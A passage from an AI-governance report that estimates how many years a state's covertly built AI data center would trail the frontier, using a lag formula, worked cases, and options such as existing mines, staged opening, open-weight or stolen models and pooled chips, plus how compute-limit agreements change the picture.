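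shortfall = (g^T × a^T) ÷ (s × a^(T − d)) = g^T × a^d ÷ s

The frontier's effective compute grows by a factor of g × a each year, so the lag is the number of years it needs to grow by the size of the shortfall. Taking natural logarithms (ln) gives:

lag = (T ln g + d ln a + ln(1/s)) ÷ (ln g + ln a)

This calculation treats two models with the same effective compute as equally capable. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for this. It places 179 models on a single capability scale and finds that capability rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

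### A worked case

Suppose frontier training compute grows fivefold a year and better methods add a further threefold, so g = 5 and a = 3. The hidden site takes 4 years to build, like the dug site in the earlier example, and the open one takes 1.5 years, which is quick for an open build. Both sites then train for half a year, so T is 4.5 for the hidden site and 2 for the open one.

This case uses a size of s = 0.25. A site with 100,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed would perform about 6 × 10²⁶ operations in half a year. If frontier runs grew fivefold in the year after Grok 4, they reached about 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations in July 2026, which is four times as much. Because the size is measured against the July 2026 frontier, the case starts with a decision in that month.

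If the program has free access to current methods, d is zero:

hidden lag = (4.5 × 1.61 + 1.39) ÷ (1.61 + 1.10) ≈ 3.2 years

open lag = (2 × 1.61 + 1.39) ÷ (1.61 + 1.10) ≈ 1.7 years

If the program learns nothing new after the decision, its methods are frozen and d equals T. The table gives both versions.

| | Open build | Hidden build |
|---|---|---|
| First model finished | July 2028 | January 2031 |
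| **With current methods** | | |
| Shortfall in effective compute | 100× | 5,600× |
| Lag | 1.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Frontier had reached this level by | October 2026 | October 2027 |
| **With frozen methods** | | |
| Shortfall in effective compute | 900× | 780,000× |
| Lag | 2.5 years | 5.0 years |
| Frontier had reached this level by | January 2026 | January 2026 |

If methods don't change, the two sites produce equally good models because they have the same chips and methods. The hidden site produces its model 2.5 years later, so each extra month of construction adds a month of lag.

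With current methods, the hidden site's model is better than the open site's. Its researchers have had 2.5 more years of improvements, which multiply its effective compute by about 16. The frontier takes about a year to gain that much, so 2.5 extra years of building cost only 1.5 years of progress. Each extra month adds about 0.6 months to the lag, which is the share of frontier progress that comes from growing compute:

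ln g ÷ (ln g + ln a) = 1.61 ÷ 2.71 ≈ 0.6

Most real programs would fall between these versions. *Plan A*, a proposal for an international slowdown from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives a rough guide to how fast a program could improve its methods on its own. It estimates that an explosion of AI-driven research would go six times slower with a tenth of the research compute, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. If ordinary research slowed down as much, the hidden program would make nine months' worth of progress in 4.5 years. Its methods would be 3.75 years old and its lag would be 4.7 years, close to that of the frozen case.

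On the capability scale that Ho and colleagues use, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. By their average estimate of how much compute raises capability, a 5,600-fold shortfall corresponds to about 1.4 times the gap between those two models, and the open site's 100-fold shortfall corresponds to about three-quarters of it.

Changing the half-year training time would have little effect on the lag, because a longer run gives the program more compute but also gives the frontier more time to advance. With current methods, the lag is shortest when training lasts 1 ÷ ln g years, or about seven and a half months. Compared with a six-month run, training for that long would save only about three days, while training for three months would add almost six weeks and training for a full year would add about two weeks. The best length is fairly close to the nine-month limit that Epoch AI calculated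 for commercial runs.

### Buying the chips last

The worked case assumes that the program buys chips as good as those available on decision day. A program that buys its chips just before opening has to decide only on its power supply early, and can fill the site with newer chips that do more work for the same electricity.

Let h be the yearly improvement in performance per watt and c the number of years between the decision and the purchase. The program's compute is then h^c times as large, which shortens the lag by:

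c ln h ÷ (ln g + ln a)

Suppose h is 1.6, as in the earlier comparison of old and new chips. Chips bought after four years would then do 6.6 times as much work, which cuts the hidden site's lag from 3.2 years to 2.5. The open site waits only 1.5 years, so its lag falls less, from 1.7 years to 1.4. The hidden site's 2.5 extra years of building then add just over one year to its lag.

If money limits the program more than power does, h is 1.49, the yearly improvement in performance per dollar, and the hidden site's lag is 2.6 years.

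A secret buyer probably couldn't get 100,000 chips at once. If it instead filled an equal share of the site's power capacity with chips each month over the last two years of construction, its lag would be almost 2.7 years, only two months longer than if all the chips arrived on the last day. The program can therefore get most of the benefit of buying late without perfect timing. But its engineers must design power and cooling systems for chips that don't exist yet, and it needs a chip supply that inspectors haven't cut off by the time it buys.

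Earlier generations of chips were used for frontier training for about four years, according to the think tank IFP. Chips bought on decision day would be that old when the hidden site opened.

### What equality would take

To match the frontier with its first model, a program needs a shortfall of 1. With current methods and chips bought at the start, the condition is:

s = g^T

The state would have to start building a hidden site able to supply about 1,400 (5^4.5) times the training compute of the largest frontier run at the time. If that run used 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations, the site would need about 560 million H100s running for half a year, more than 370 times the computing capacity of Colossus 2. An open builder would need 25 times the compute of that run, or about 10 million H100s.

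Buying the chips last reduces the hidden site's requirement by a factor of 6.6. But the state would still have to secretly supply enough electricity for 85 million H100s, or roughly 145 gigawatts. If the site's methods are frozen and its chips are bought early, the requirement rises to almost 200,000 times the starting run. No plausible hidden site could meet any of these requirements if the frontier grew at this pace.

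### Varying the build time and the size

A 4-year hidden build takes 2.5 years longer than a 1.5-year open one. The next table uses the build times estimated in the earlier comparison of disguised and dug sites, and keeps g = 5, a = 3 and s = 0.25. The chips are again as good as those available on decision day.

| Site | Build time | Lag, current methods | Lag, frozen methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open build | 27 months | 2.1 years | 3.3 years |
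| Disguised building, low estimate | 30 months | 2.3 years | 3.5 years |
| Disguised building, high estimate | 45 months | 3.0 years | 4.8 years |
| Dug site, low estimate | 36 months | 2.6 years | 4.0 years |
| Dug site, high estimate | 63 months | 3.9 years | 6.3 years |

A state that can disguise its site well falls only about two months further behind in AI progress than an open builder, if it can follow current methods. Nearly all of its lag comes from building a site smaller than the frontier's and from the time any construction takes. In the worst case for a dug site, secrecy adds about 21 months to the lag with current methods and 36 months with frozen ones.

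Halving the site's size puts it about three months further behind, whatever the build time. A site a tenth as large would be about ten months further behind. These added delays are small because the frontier's effective compute grows 15-fold every year in this case, so it doubles quickly.

The size a hidden program could reach is uncertain. AI Futures Project estimates that China, if it started a year before an agreement, could secretly divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. If the largest frontier run used 5% of the world's compute, which is a guess, the relative size would be between 0.02 and 0.28. With the four-year build and current methods, the lag would be between 3.1 and 4.1 years. The worked case uses 0.25, which is close to the top of the size range, so it may understate the lag.

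### Varying the pace of progress

The next table returns to the build times of 1.5 and 4 years, with s = 0.25. The lags are in years.

| g | a | Open build, current methods | Hidden build, current methods | Hidden build, methods one year old | Hidden build, frozen methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 2.5 | 3 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.7 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
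| 6 | 3 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 6 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 10 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 4.8 |

Varying the growth rate of compute within Epoch AI's range of 4 to 6 hardly changes the lag. How fast methods improve matters much more. When they improve quickly, a program that can keep up with them has a short lag, because less of the frontier's progress comes from the chips that the program lacks. But falling a year behind on methods then adds more to the lag, about five months if a is 3 and more than eight months if a is 50.

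Unfortunately, a is also the number researchers know least about. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, but their results range from no improvement to 50-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold for better algorithms and better data combined, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Its author says this best guess might change from one day to the next.

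The threefold rate in the worked case is therefore probably too low, which can be checked against the frontier's overall pace. Ho and colleagues find that the best models gain 0.55 points a year on their scale, about 0.30 of it from better methods. The remaining 0.25 would require training compute to grow about 4.5-fold a year, which agrees well with Epoch AI's direct measurements. On these figures, slightly less than half of progress comes from compute, so each extra month of building sets a program with current methods back about two weeks.

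### Checking the formula against 2023 to 2026

Suppose a state decided in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, to build a site that could train one model the size of GPT-4, and the site finishes its first model in November 2026. The site's relative size is 1, and T is about 3.7 years.

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 25,000 Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100. If the chips ran for 90 days at 35% of their peak speed, they performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the largest runs of November 2026 would use about 365 times as many.

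| Assumptions | Lag | Frontier had reached this level by |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen methods | 44 months | March 2023 |
| g = 5, a = 3 | 26 months | September 2024 |
| g = 5, a = 6 | 21 months | February 2025 |
| g = 5, a = 10 | 18 months | May 2025 |
| g = 1.9, a = 7 | 11 months | December 2025 |

The last row fits the rates to GPT-4 and GPT-5. Epoch AI puts GPT-5's training compute at about a fifth of Grok 4's, which would make it around 10²⁶ operations. That is about five times what GPT-4 used 29 months earlier, or 1.9-fold growth a year. This growth explains about a quarter of GPT-5's higher score, so better methods must explain the rest. GPT-5 was not one of the largest training runs, whose compute grew much faster.

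DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a real model, provides a harder test. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it in September 2025, having trained it with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a fifth of GPT-4's total. It scored 65.9 on an index of ten benchmarks from the firm Artificial Analysis, according to Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. GPT-4 scores between 20 and 25 on that index, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the strongest models of February 2025, scored 49.9.

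DeepSeek's model therefore did better than a leading model from seven months earlier. With g = 5 and a = 3, the formula predicts that a training run of that size would match the frontier of August 2023. Even with the rates fitted to GPT-5, it predicts a match with the frontier of June 2024, so the formula badly overstates how far behind DeepSeek was.

Part of the error may come from the index. In the discussion of Scher's post, one critic argued that developers tune later models more closely to benchmarks. Reasoning models also use more compute to answer questions, which the formula doesn't count. But as a follower, DeepSeek could also learn from stronger models.

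Scher expects the compute needed to catch up with a given capability to fall 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. In the worked case, the frontier's effective compute grows 15-fold a year, so a follower improving 20-fold a year on the same chips would narrow the gap. After 4.5 years, the hidden program would be almost level with the frontier. If the compute needed fell only 2-fold a year, the bottom of Scher's interval, the program would be 3.9 years behind.

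The fast rate couldn't continue up to the frontier. Epoch AI notes that distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, makes an existing level of capability cheaper to reach but doesn't by itself make higher levels possible. A hidden program would also need access to strong models and their outputs. The DeepSeek comparison suggests that the 3.2-year lag is too long for a hidden program with the same access as an open company. The comparison is much less informative about an isolated program, for which the frozen case is a better guide.

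### Where growth may not be steady

The formula makes the demanding assumption that g and a stay constant. If the frontier grew 1,400-fold by January 2031, as in the equality condition, its developers would themselves need the equivalent of 560 million H100s for a six-month run.

The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, which comes to about 62-fold over 4.5 years. For the largest run to grow 1,400-fold in that time, its share of new chips would have to rise about 23-fold, or less if runs also became longer and used each chip more efficiently.

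If training compute instead grows fivefold for one more year and 2.5-fold a year after that, the hidden site's shortfall with current methods falls from 5,600-fold to about 500-fold. Its lag falls only from 3.2 years to 3.1, because the frontier also takes longer to advance by any given amount. The lag in years can therefore stay nearly the same even when the leading models' advantage changes greatly.

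Slower growth in compute would probably slow algorithmic progress too. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models algorithmic progress as depending on the compute available for experiments, with new ideas getting harder to find over time. The model leaves out research labor, which is a strong simplification. But a University of Chicago study, described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, found that the largest algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test.

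If yearly gains from better methods fell from 3-fold to 1.7-fold when compute growth slowed, the hidden site's lag would rise to 3.9 years, even though its shortfall stayed at about 500-fold. If AI assistance sped up research instead, the lag in years could shrink even as the leading models moved further ahead.

### Where compute may matter less, or more

The formula also assumes that the hidden program trails the frontier mainly because it has less training compute. Epoch AI points out that capabilities improved in a recent year when training compute grew little, and thinks better data is the most likely reason. If so, a hidden site could gain more from good data than from opening a few months sooner.

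An important counterargument is that the formula assumes a new method multiplies the effective compute of a small site and a large one equally. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small language models with older and newer designs. They compared the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, with the LSTM, which it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

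Gundlach and colleagues estimate that two advances whose benefits grow with compute explain 88% of the efficiency gains they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale. These were the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Most of the other improvements they tested helped by the same factor at every size, but those gains were small, under tenfold altogether.

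This could set a hidden site back even if its operators know every current method. Suppose new methods improve its fixed-size runs only twofold a year but improve the frontier's growing runs threefold. After 4.5 years, that difference adds another factor of 6 to the shortfall and lengthens the lag from 3.2 years to 3.9.

The evidence is still weak at the scale of a hidden site. Gundlach and colleagues ran tiny experiments and extrapolated to about 10²³ operations, but a hidden site would train models with thousands of times more compute than that. They also didn't test better data or the reasoning training that has driven much of the recent progress. DeepSeek's result suggests that later methods can help small runs a great deal.

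### Opening in stages

A real site may open in stages. Like a commercial developer, a hidden program could start training as soon as its first building was ready.

Suppose half of the hidden site opens a year before the rest. T falls from 4.5 years to 3.5 and s falls from 0.25 to 0.125. With current methods, the lag of the first model falls from 3.2 years to 2.8. Opening the first half shortens the lag whenever the program can do it more than about five months before the whole site would be ready:

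ln 2 ÷ ln g = 0.69 ÷ 1.61 ≈ 0.43 years

The first model would be less capable than one trained on the whole site, even though its lag would be shorter. A program trying to cross a fixed danger threshold might prefer to wait for the whole site if half of it wasn't enough.

If the state adds no chips after the site opens, a program using current methods falls behind by about another seven months each year, and one using frozen methods by a full year. A site using current methods that opens 3.2 years behind in January 2031 would be about 4.4 years behind two years later, so a state that wants to keep up has to continue building in secret after its first model is finished.

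## What could shorten the lag

A hidden program that spends four years building underground and has access to current methods finishes its first model about 38 months behind the frontier. It could shorten that lag by opening its site sooner, having more compute, or using models that others have already trained. At the growth rates in the worked case, opening the same site a year earlier shortens the lag by about seven months, as does making the site five times as large.

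### Mines and bunkers

Much of an underground site's delay comes from digging, so a program could save time by using an existing space. Most commercial underground data centers do this, according to the newsletter Data Center Richness.

The best-documented case is Lefdal, a data center in a former olivine mine on the Norwegian coast. The first equipment was about to go in when ZDNet published *The abandoned mine that's being transformed into a datacenter*. Datacenters.com's *Unusual Data Center Locations?* (2015) dates that article to late August 2015. The owners expected their first tenants a year later. Data Centre Solutions' *Intelligent industrialisation of the data centre* gives the opening date as May 10, 2017, which was about nine months late and 20 months after the first equipment went in.

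Lefdal opened with 45 MW of power and cooling, but its early customers needed little of it. One planned to start with a single shipping container, according to the trade publication DCD's *Lefdal Mine Datacenter officially opens*. DCD's *Data mining* (2025) reports that customers were using 80 MW by December 2025. That slow growth probably reflects a shortage of customers more than slow construction. Customers typically move in about 12 months after signing a contract, and each hall provides 10 to 15 MW. Before the opening, Lefdal's marketing director said a fitted container could be running in six to eight weeks, according to DCD's *Europe's biggest data center to open in Måløy, Norway*.

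The mine has 12 hectares of floor space, four times what the example site needs, and its galleries are at least 11 meters high. Power was harder to get, and Lefdal added a connection to the regional high-voltage network only in April 2023.

Newer chips make a mine of this size more useful. The example site needs about 150 MW for 100,000 H100s, so 45 MW would support only about 30,000. However, Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* projects that a site in northern Norway will run 265,000 H100-equivalents on 92 MW by the end of 2026. At that ratio, and with the 15% overhead that Lefdal guarantees, 45 MW would support about 113,000 H100-equivalents. A secret buyer might have to use older chips, though.

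The timing of other conversions varies widely:

- Workers needed just under two and a half years for the main works at Trentino DataMine, inside a working Italian mine, according to ECOticias' *An active mine in the Italian Alps becomes a $58 million underground* (2026).
- Construction inside a former Finnish paper mill began in January 2026, and the European supercomputing project LUMI aims to have the data center ready in spring 2027, about 15 months later.
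- NATO left an ammunition store at Rennesøy, in Norway, in 1997, and a data center business started there only in 2013, according to DLA Piper (2026). The local authority spent part of that time looking for a user, so the gap isn't a construction time. The operator, Green Mountain, can expand the site to 26 MW, according to Baxtel's *Green Mountain SVG1-Rennesøy*.

Green Mountain built its next data center much faster, in five months from December 2013 to May 2014, according to Data Centre Solutions' *Prefab enables fast build at Green Mountain's second data centre*. That site was above ground, on previously developed land with 10 MW already available. Having power ready may save more time on a small data center than having a cave.

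In the worked example, using a mine eliminates 14 months of tunneling and excavation but still leaves 10 months of lining and ventilation. The halls are then ready for chips in month 29, but power doesn't arrive until month 33, so the site opens in month 38 instead of month 48. Opening 10 months earlier shortens the lag by about 6 months. If the mine also had enough power, the program would save all 14 months and shorten its lag by about 8.

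A state may not have a suitable mine, though, since it needs one that is large, dry and close to a power supply.

### Opening one hall at a time

Commercial developers rarely wait to finish a whole campus before opening its first buildings. Vantage broke ground on a ten-building, 1.4 GW campus in Texas in late 2025 and planned to open the first building in the second half of 2026, according to w.media's *Vantage Data Centers breaks ground on data center campus in Texas* (2025). Baxtel's *Applied Digital Starts Work on 430MW Data Center Campus* describes a similar plan, with two 150 MW buildings due to start operating in mid-2027 and possibly much more capacity in 2028.

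Staging gives a program an earlier start with a smaller site. If a fraction f of the site opens t years early, the lag of the first model falls by:

(t ln g − ln(1/f)) ÷ (ln g + ln a)

In the worked case, half the site would have to open about 5 months early to shorten the lag. A quarter of the site would have to open more than 10 months early, and a tenth about 17 months early.

At the dug site, crews could dig, line and equip half the halls by month 27. But if the power all arrives at once in month 33, that half can't open until month 38, 10 months before the full site. Opening it then would shorten the lag by only about 3 months, and opening just a quarter of the site in month 38 wouldn't shorten it at all.

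If the power also came in stages, a quarter of the site could open in month 24, two years before the rest. That would shorten the lag by about 8 months. Builders would have to keep excavating near running computers, but this seems manageable. When DCD visited Lefdal in 2025, construction noise echoed through the mine while customers' machines were running.

### Starting before the agreement

A state that expects an agreement could start building a secret data center before it signs. This would not yet break any rule, and the state may be able to buy chips and hire workers almost as fast as a commercial developer.

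One large site in Epoch AI's database shows how much work a state could finish before an agreement takes effect. Satellite images first showed site preparation in October 2023. By May 2026 the first building had a roof, and Epoch AI expected two buildings to be fully running by the end of the year. If an agreement had taken effect that May, only about 8 months of a 39-month project would have remained.

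How much an early start shortens the lag depends on how the state sizes its site. If it always builds a site with a quarter of the frontier's training compute on decision day, starting earlier makes every date earlier and leaves the lag unchanged. If it always builds a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, starting earlier makes the site larger relative to the frontier. By this report's earlier estimates, such a site had about a quarter of the compute of the largest run in July 2026, but slightly more than the largest run of July 2025. For a site of this fixed size, each year of head start therefore shortens the lag by about 7 months.

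Starting two years before an agreement would shorten the lag by 14 months, but few governments could predict an agreement that far ahead. Chips bought that early would also be old when the site opened. The verification framework of Baker and colleagues covers hidden data centers and large collections of chips regardless of when the state acquired them, so inspectors would have to trace purchases made before the agreement. If they couldn't, starting early would also let the program obtain the chips it needs.

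### Public models

A program could start with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, instead of training its first model from scratch. The best open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones.

Epoch AI estimated how far open models lagged behind the leading model on each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026. It took the best open model available that day and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. This test is lenient because an open model counts as having caught up if it wins in just 5% of simulated comparisons. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the lag rose to six months. The average gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index was 8 points, or six to seven months of progress at the recent rate.

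Tests of particular skills give similar figures. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a delay of about seven months on a test of assembling IKEA furniture from photos. Britain's AI Security Institute found that open models were four to seven months behind in cybersecurity, down from six to ten months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

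The real delay may be longer. Developers of open models seem to tune them more closely to public tests, and *How far behind are open models?* finds that those tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Leading companies also keep some of their best models private. An estimate of 4 to 12 months seems reasonable.

If releases continue at this pace, a hidden program could download a model only 4 to 12 months behind the frontier, while the one it trains itself would be 38 months behind. But every other state could download the same model, so the site would be useful for running more copies of it or improving it.

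If releases stop on the day the state decides to build, the public model becomes much less useful. After 4.5 years it would be about five years behind, the same as a model the program trained with frozen methods. A program that kept up with current methods would do better to train its own model. Models already public would remain available because, as AISI points out, an open-weight release can't be reversed.

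### Further training

Training from scratch starts with random parameters and takes trillions of word fragments. Further training adjusts the parameters of a finished model. A developer can feed the model more text, have it imitate a stronger model's answers, or use reinforcement learning.

Epoch AI's data give some idea of how much compute this takes. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train and scores 133 on Epoch AI's index. DeepSeek-V3.2, a descendant released a year later, is listed at 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations and scores 146. If the later total includes the original run, as it appears to, DeepSeek gained 13 points with about a quarter more compute. The frontier gained about 12 points over the same year.

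Moonshot, another Chinese company, used more compute for further training. Kimi K2 took 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and the total for Kimi K2.5 was 5.8 × 10²⁴, so the further training used almost as much compute as the original run. The score rose by about 7 points.

A thousand H100s running at 40% of peak speed could perform DeepSeek's extra operations in 26 days and Moonshot's in 81. Reinforcement learning usually uses chips less efficiently, so the real times would be longer. Even so, a program could do this work on a small cluster years before its main site opened.

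Imitation can take even less. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that about 4 billion word fragments of output are enough to transfer skills from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to a smaller one. By the usual rule of thumb, one pass over that much data with a 32-billion-parameter model takes:

6 × 32 billion × 4 billion ≈ 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP

A single H100 could do this in about three weeks. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter imitation of R1 scored 72.6% on a mathematics contest, compared with 79.8% for R1. The smallest imitation, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9%.

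These figures cover only the final training runs. Developers also need good reinforcement learning tasks and compute for experiments. MiniMax and Z.ai use much more compute on experiments than on final runs, even though they can study what the leaders publish. The gains may also be hard to repeat, because much of DeepSeek's improvement came from teaching its model to reason, which helped far more than most new methods do.

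Epoch AI weakly guesses that a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute can narrow the gap severalfold by training on the outputs of the leaders' models, but probably can't close it. In the lag formula, a threefold to fivefold gain in efficiency shortens the lag by 5 to 7 months. However, Interconnects' *Kimi K3* judges that copying contributed little to Moonshot's newer Kimi K3, which came close to the best closed models with far fewer resources. If so, skilled developers can stay near the frontier mostly through their own work, though a hidden program might not be able to follow public research as Moonshot can.

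Copying methods takes time too. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein model, within seven months of its release. If the hidden program stayed half a year behind on methods, its lag would grow by only about two months, compared with almost two years if its methods stopped improving.

The delay for open models measures how long ago the frontier was at their current level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this from the time a follower will need to reach today's frontier, which depends on its compute and talent. A program with a six-month-old model and few chips might need much longer than six months to get there.

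### Stolen weights

A thief who copies a model's parameters, or weights, can run the model without having trained it. Baker and colleagues require any verification system to protect against theft, because inspectors' equipment could itself expose models, data and code.

Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Llama 3.1-405B fits on one server with eight H100s when it uses 8-bit numbers. Frontier models may be much bigger, but a site with 100,000 chips could run many copies of them.

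The value of a stolen model depends mainly on when the theft happens. A program that stole the newest model just before its site opened would start at the frontier, eliminating the 38-month lag. If the theft happened on the day the state decided to build, the model would be four and a half years old by the time the site could finish training its own. The stolen model would then be worse than one the site could train with current methods, and only about six months ahead of one trained with frozen methods.

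A stolen frontier model would also be 12 months behind after a year, or about 14 points on the index, unless the program improved it. DeepSeek's record suggests that further training could make up much of that gap for a while. But the weights don't come with the original data, the training code or the staff who know why earlier attempts failed, so building a successor is much harder than running the copy. To keep up, the program would need repeated thefts or its own large training runs, and developers would probably tighten security after discovering the first theft.

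A stolen model might help the thief with AI research, which the leading companies already use their best models for. Those companies would still have more chips for running the model and testing the ideas it generates.

Nobody outside the developers knows enough about their security to reliably estimate the chance that a model will be stolen. A state that plans a four-year build can't count on having a frontier model when the site opens.

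### Pooling a nation's chips

A government could also take over AI chips that are spread among many companies. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated what the United States could do if it consolidated private computing and spent about $244 billion a year on AI. That is 0.8% of GDP, the same share it once spent on the Apollo program.

One analysis found that a project that pooled chips and sped up construction could complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, about two years ahead of the existing trend. It would need 27 million H100-equivalents and 7.4 GW, which is more than New York City's average electricity use. Pooling chips without speeding up construction would give one developer four to five times as much compute as the largest existing project, which is roughly a one-year advance.

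These figures cover only progress in training compute. In the worked case, compute grows 25-fold in two years, which would shorten a hidden program's lag by 14 months. Pooling alone would shorten it by 6 or 7 months.

Little of this could be done in secret. The project would have 18 times the computing capacity of Colossus 2, and most of its chips would come from data centers that other countries already know about. Under an agreement, inspectors would be watching those sites, and customers would notice if their cloud services disappeared. Berg and Ho didn't assume any particular level of secrecy, and they warned that developers need time for test runs before such a large jump in scale.

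A government could shorten the lag by combining undeclared chips held by different agencies and companies. The gain would depend on how dispersed the chips were. If the largest hidden cluster had only a fifth of them, pooling would make the program five times as large and shorten its lag by about 7 months.

Berg and Ho expect government powers to speed up the electricity supply as well, for example by moving the project's turbine orders ahead of other customers'. This could save a smaller secret site some months, especially one in an existing mine, where the opening date depends on the electricity supply. But every priority order would involve more people who might ask what it was for.

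### Ranking the six

The table ranks the options by how much each could shorten the 38-month lag if it worked. All the figures depend on the growth rates in the worked case.

| Option | What it changes | Months recovered | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | Replaces the program's own first model | 0–38 | Whether a theft succeeds, and how recent the model is |
| Public models | Replaces the first model or gives it a better start | 26–34 if releases continue, 0 if they stop at the decision | Whether companies keep releasing strong models |
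| Early start of one to two years | Relative size | 7–14 | Whether the state foresees the agreement, and whether inspectors trace earlier purchases |
| Existing mine or bunker | Build time | 6–8 | Power supply |
| Opening in stages | Build time, at the cost of relative size | 3–8 | Whether power can arrive in stages |
| Pooling chips | Relative size | 0–7 | How many undeclared chips are outside the program |

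Using public models is the most dependable way to shorten the lag substantially, because it requires no theft and these models have stayed within about a year of the frontier. Starting early is the next most dependable, since a government can decide to do it on its own.

The months saved by each measure can't be added together. A program in an existing mine is already waiting for power, so opening half the site early saves no time unless some of the power comes sooner. A stolen frontier model makes a public one largely redundant. Neither model makes the site larger, so a program that starts with either still needs its own chips to train the next one.

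## What changes when an agreement slows or stops the frontier

The lags calculated so far assume that other developers keep improving their models while the hidden site is being built. A late opening leaves the site's models further behind only because the frontier advances in the meantime. If an agreement stops the frontier, the models to match are the same whether the site opens on time or two years late.

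### Catching up with a fixed ceiling

Suppose an agreement takes effect on the day the state decides to build. It fixes the capability ceiling at the level of the best existing model, and nobody can get any more chips. The hidden program has only the chips it put aside beforehand. Its relative size is s, and better methods multiply the value of its compute by a each year. After t years its best training run is worth s × a^t times the run that set the ceiling, so the program catches up when that equals 1:

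t = ln(1/s) ÷ ln a

If the site isn't open by then, the program catches up when the site opens. For a site with 1% of the frontier's training compute, the wait is ln 100 ÷ ln 1.5 ≈ 11.4 years if methods improve 1.5-fold a year, and ln 100 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years if they improve threefold.

The table's second column converts relative size into the number of H100s running for half a year, using the earlier estimate of 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations for the largest run of July 2026.

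| Relative size | H100s needed | Years to catch up, a = 1.5 | a = 2 | a = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100,000 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 40,000 | 5.7 | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| 0.01 | 4,000 | 11.4 | 6.6 | 4.2 |
| 0.001 | 400 | 17.0 | 10.0 | 6.3 |

The extra time it takes to build in secret often doesn't change when a program catches up. For example, a program with 1% of the frontier's compute and slowly improving methods catches up in year 11 whether its site opens after 27 months or 63, as long as its researchers can work on methods in the meantime.

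Build time still matters for a large site. With a relative size of 0.25 and threefold progress a year, methods would be good enough to match the best permitted model after 15 months, but the dug site in the worked case doesn't finish its first model until year 4.5. That model then has about 35 times the effective compute of the best permitted one (0.25 × 3^4.5). If the frontier keeps moving and the methods are the same, the model is 3.2 years behind.

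The threefold rate comes from a period when thousands of researchers had huge clusters and shared much of what they learned. A hidden program working alone would probably improve its methods far more slowly. With a tenth of the frontier's compute, its research might go six times slower, which is the figure the slowdown proposal Plan A gives for AI-driven research. Its methods would then improve only 1.2-fold a year, and it would need almost 13 years to catch up. If another tenfold cut in compute slowed research sixfold again, a program with 1% of the frontier's compute would need about 150 years.

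That extrapolation is very rough, and existing AI models could help such a program. But it suggests that even 1.5-fold progress is optimistic for an isolated program with 1% of the compute. How long a small program needs depends mostly on how much it can learn from everyone else.

### A halt with limits on research

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a halt led by the United States and China. They want states to postpone superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, until someone can build it safely, which they think could take decades.

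The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²² FLOP. Many existing models have already passed the higher limit. DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. People could keep using existing models, so the best new models might at first be much weaker than the best old ones.

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for verifying or enforcing an AI agreement. Four of them limit training compute, and Scher and colleagues propose the lowest limit. The table shows how long hidden sites of three sizes would take to reach each limit if their chips ran at 40% of peak speed.

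| Limit on one training run | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (Scher and colleagues) | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (one other proposal) | 10 months | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP (two other proposals) | 79 years | 8 years | 10 months |

Scher and colleagues prefer a low limit because it leaves more room for error if dangerous capabilities turn out to need little compute. It also means inspectors have to look for much smaller sites. But a program gains little just by passing 10²⁴ FLOP, since its model would initially be weaker than ones everybody can still use. To get ahead, the program would have to match the best old models, as in the calculation above, or improve one of them.

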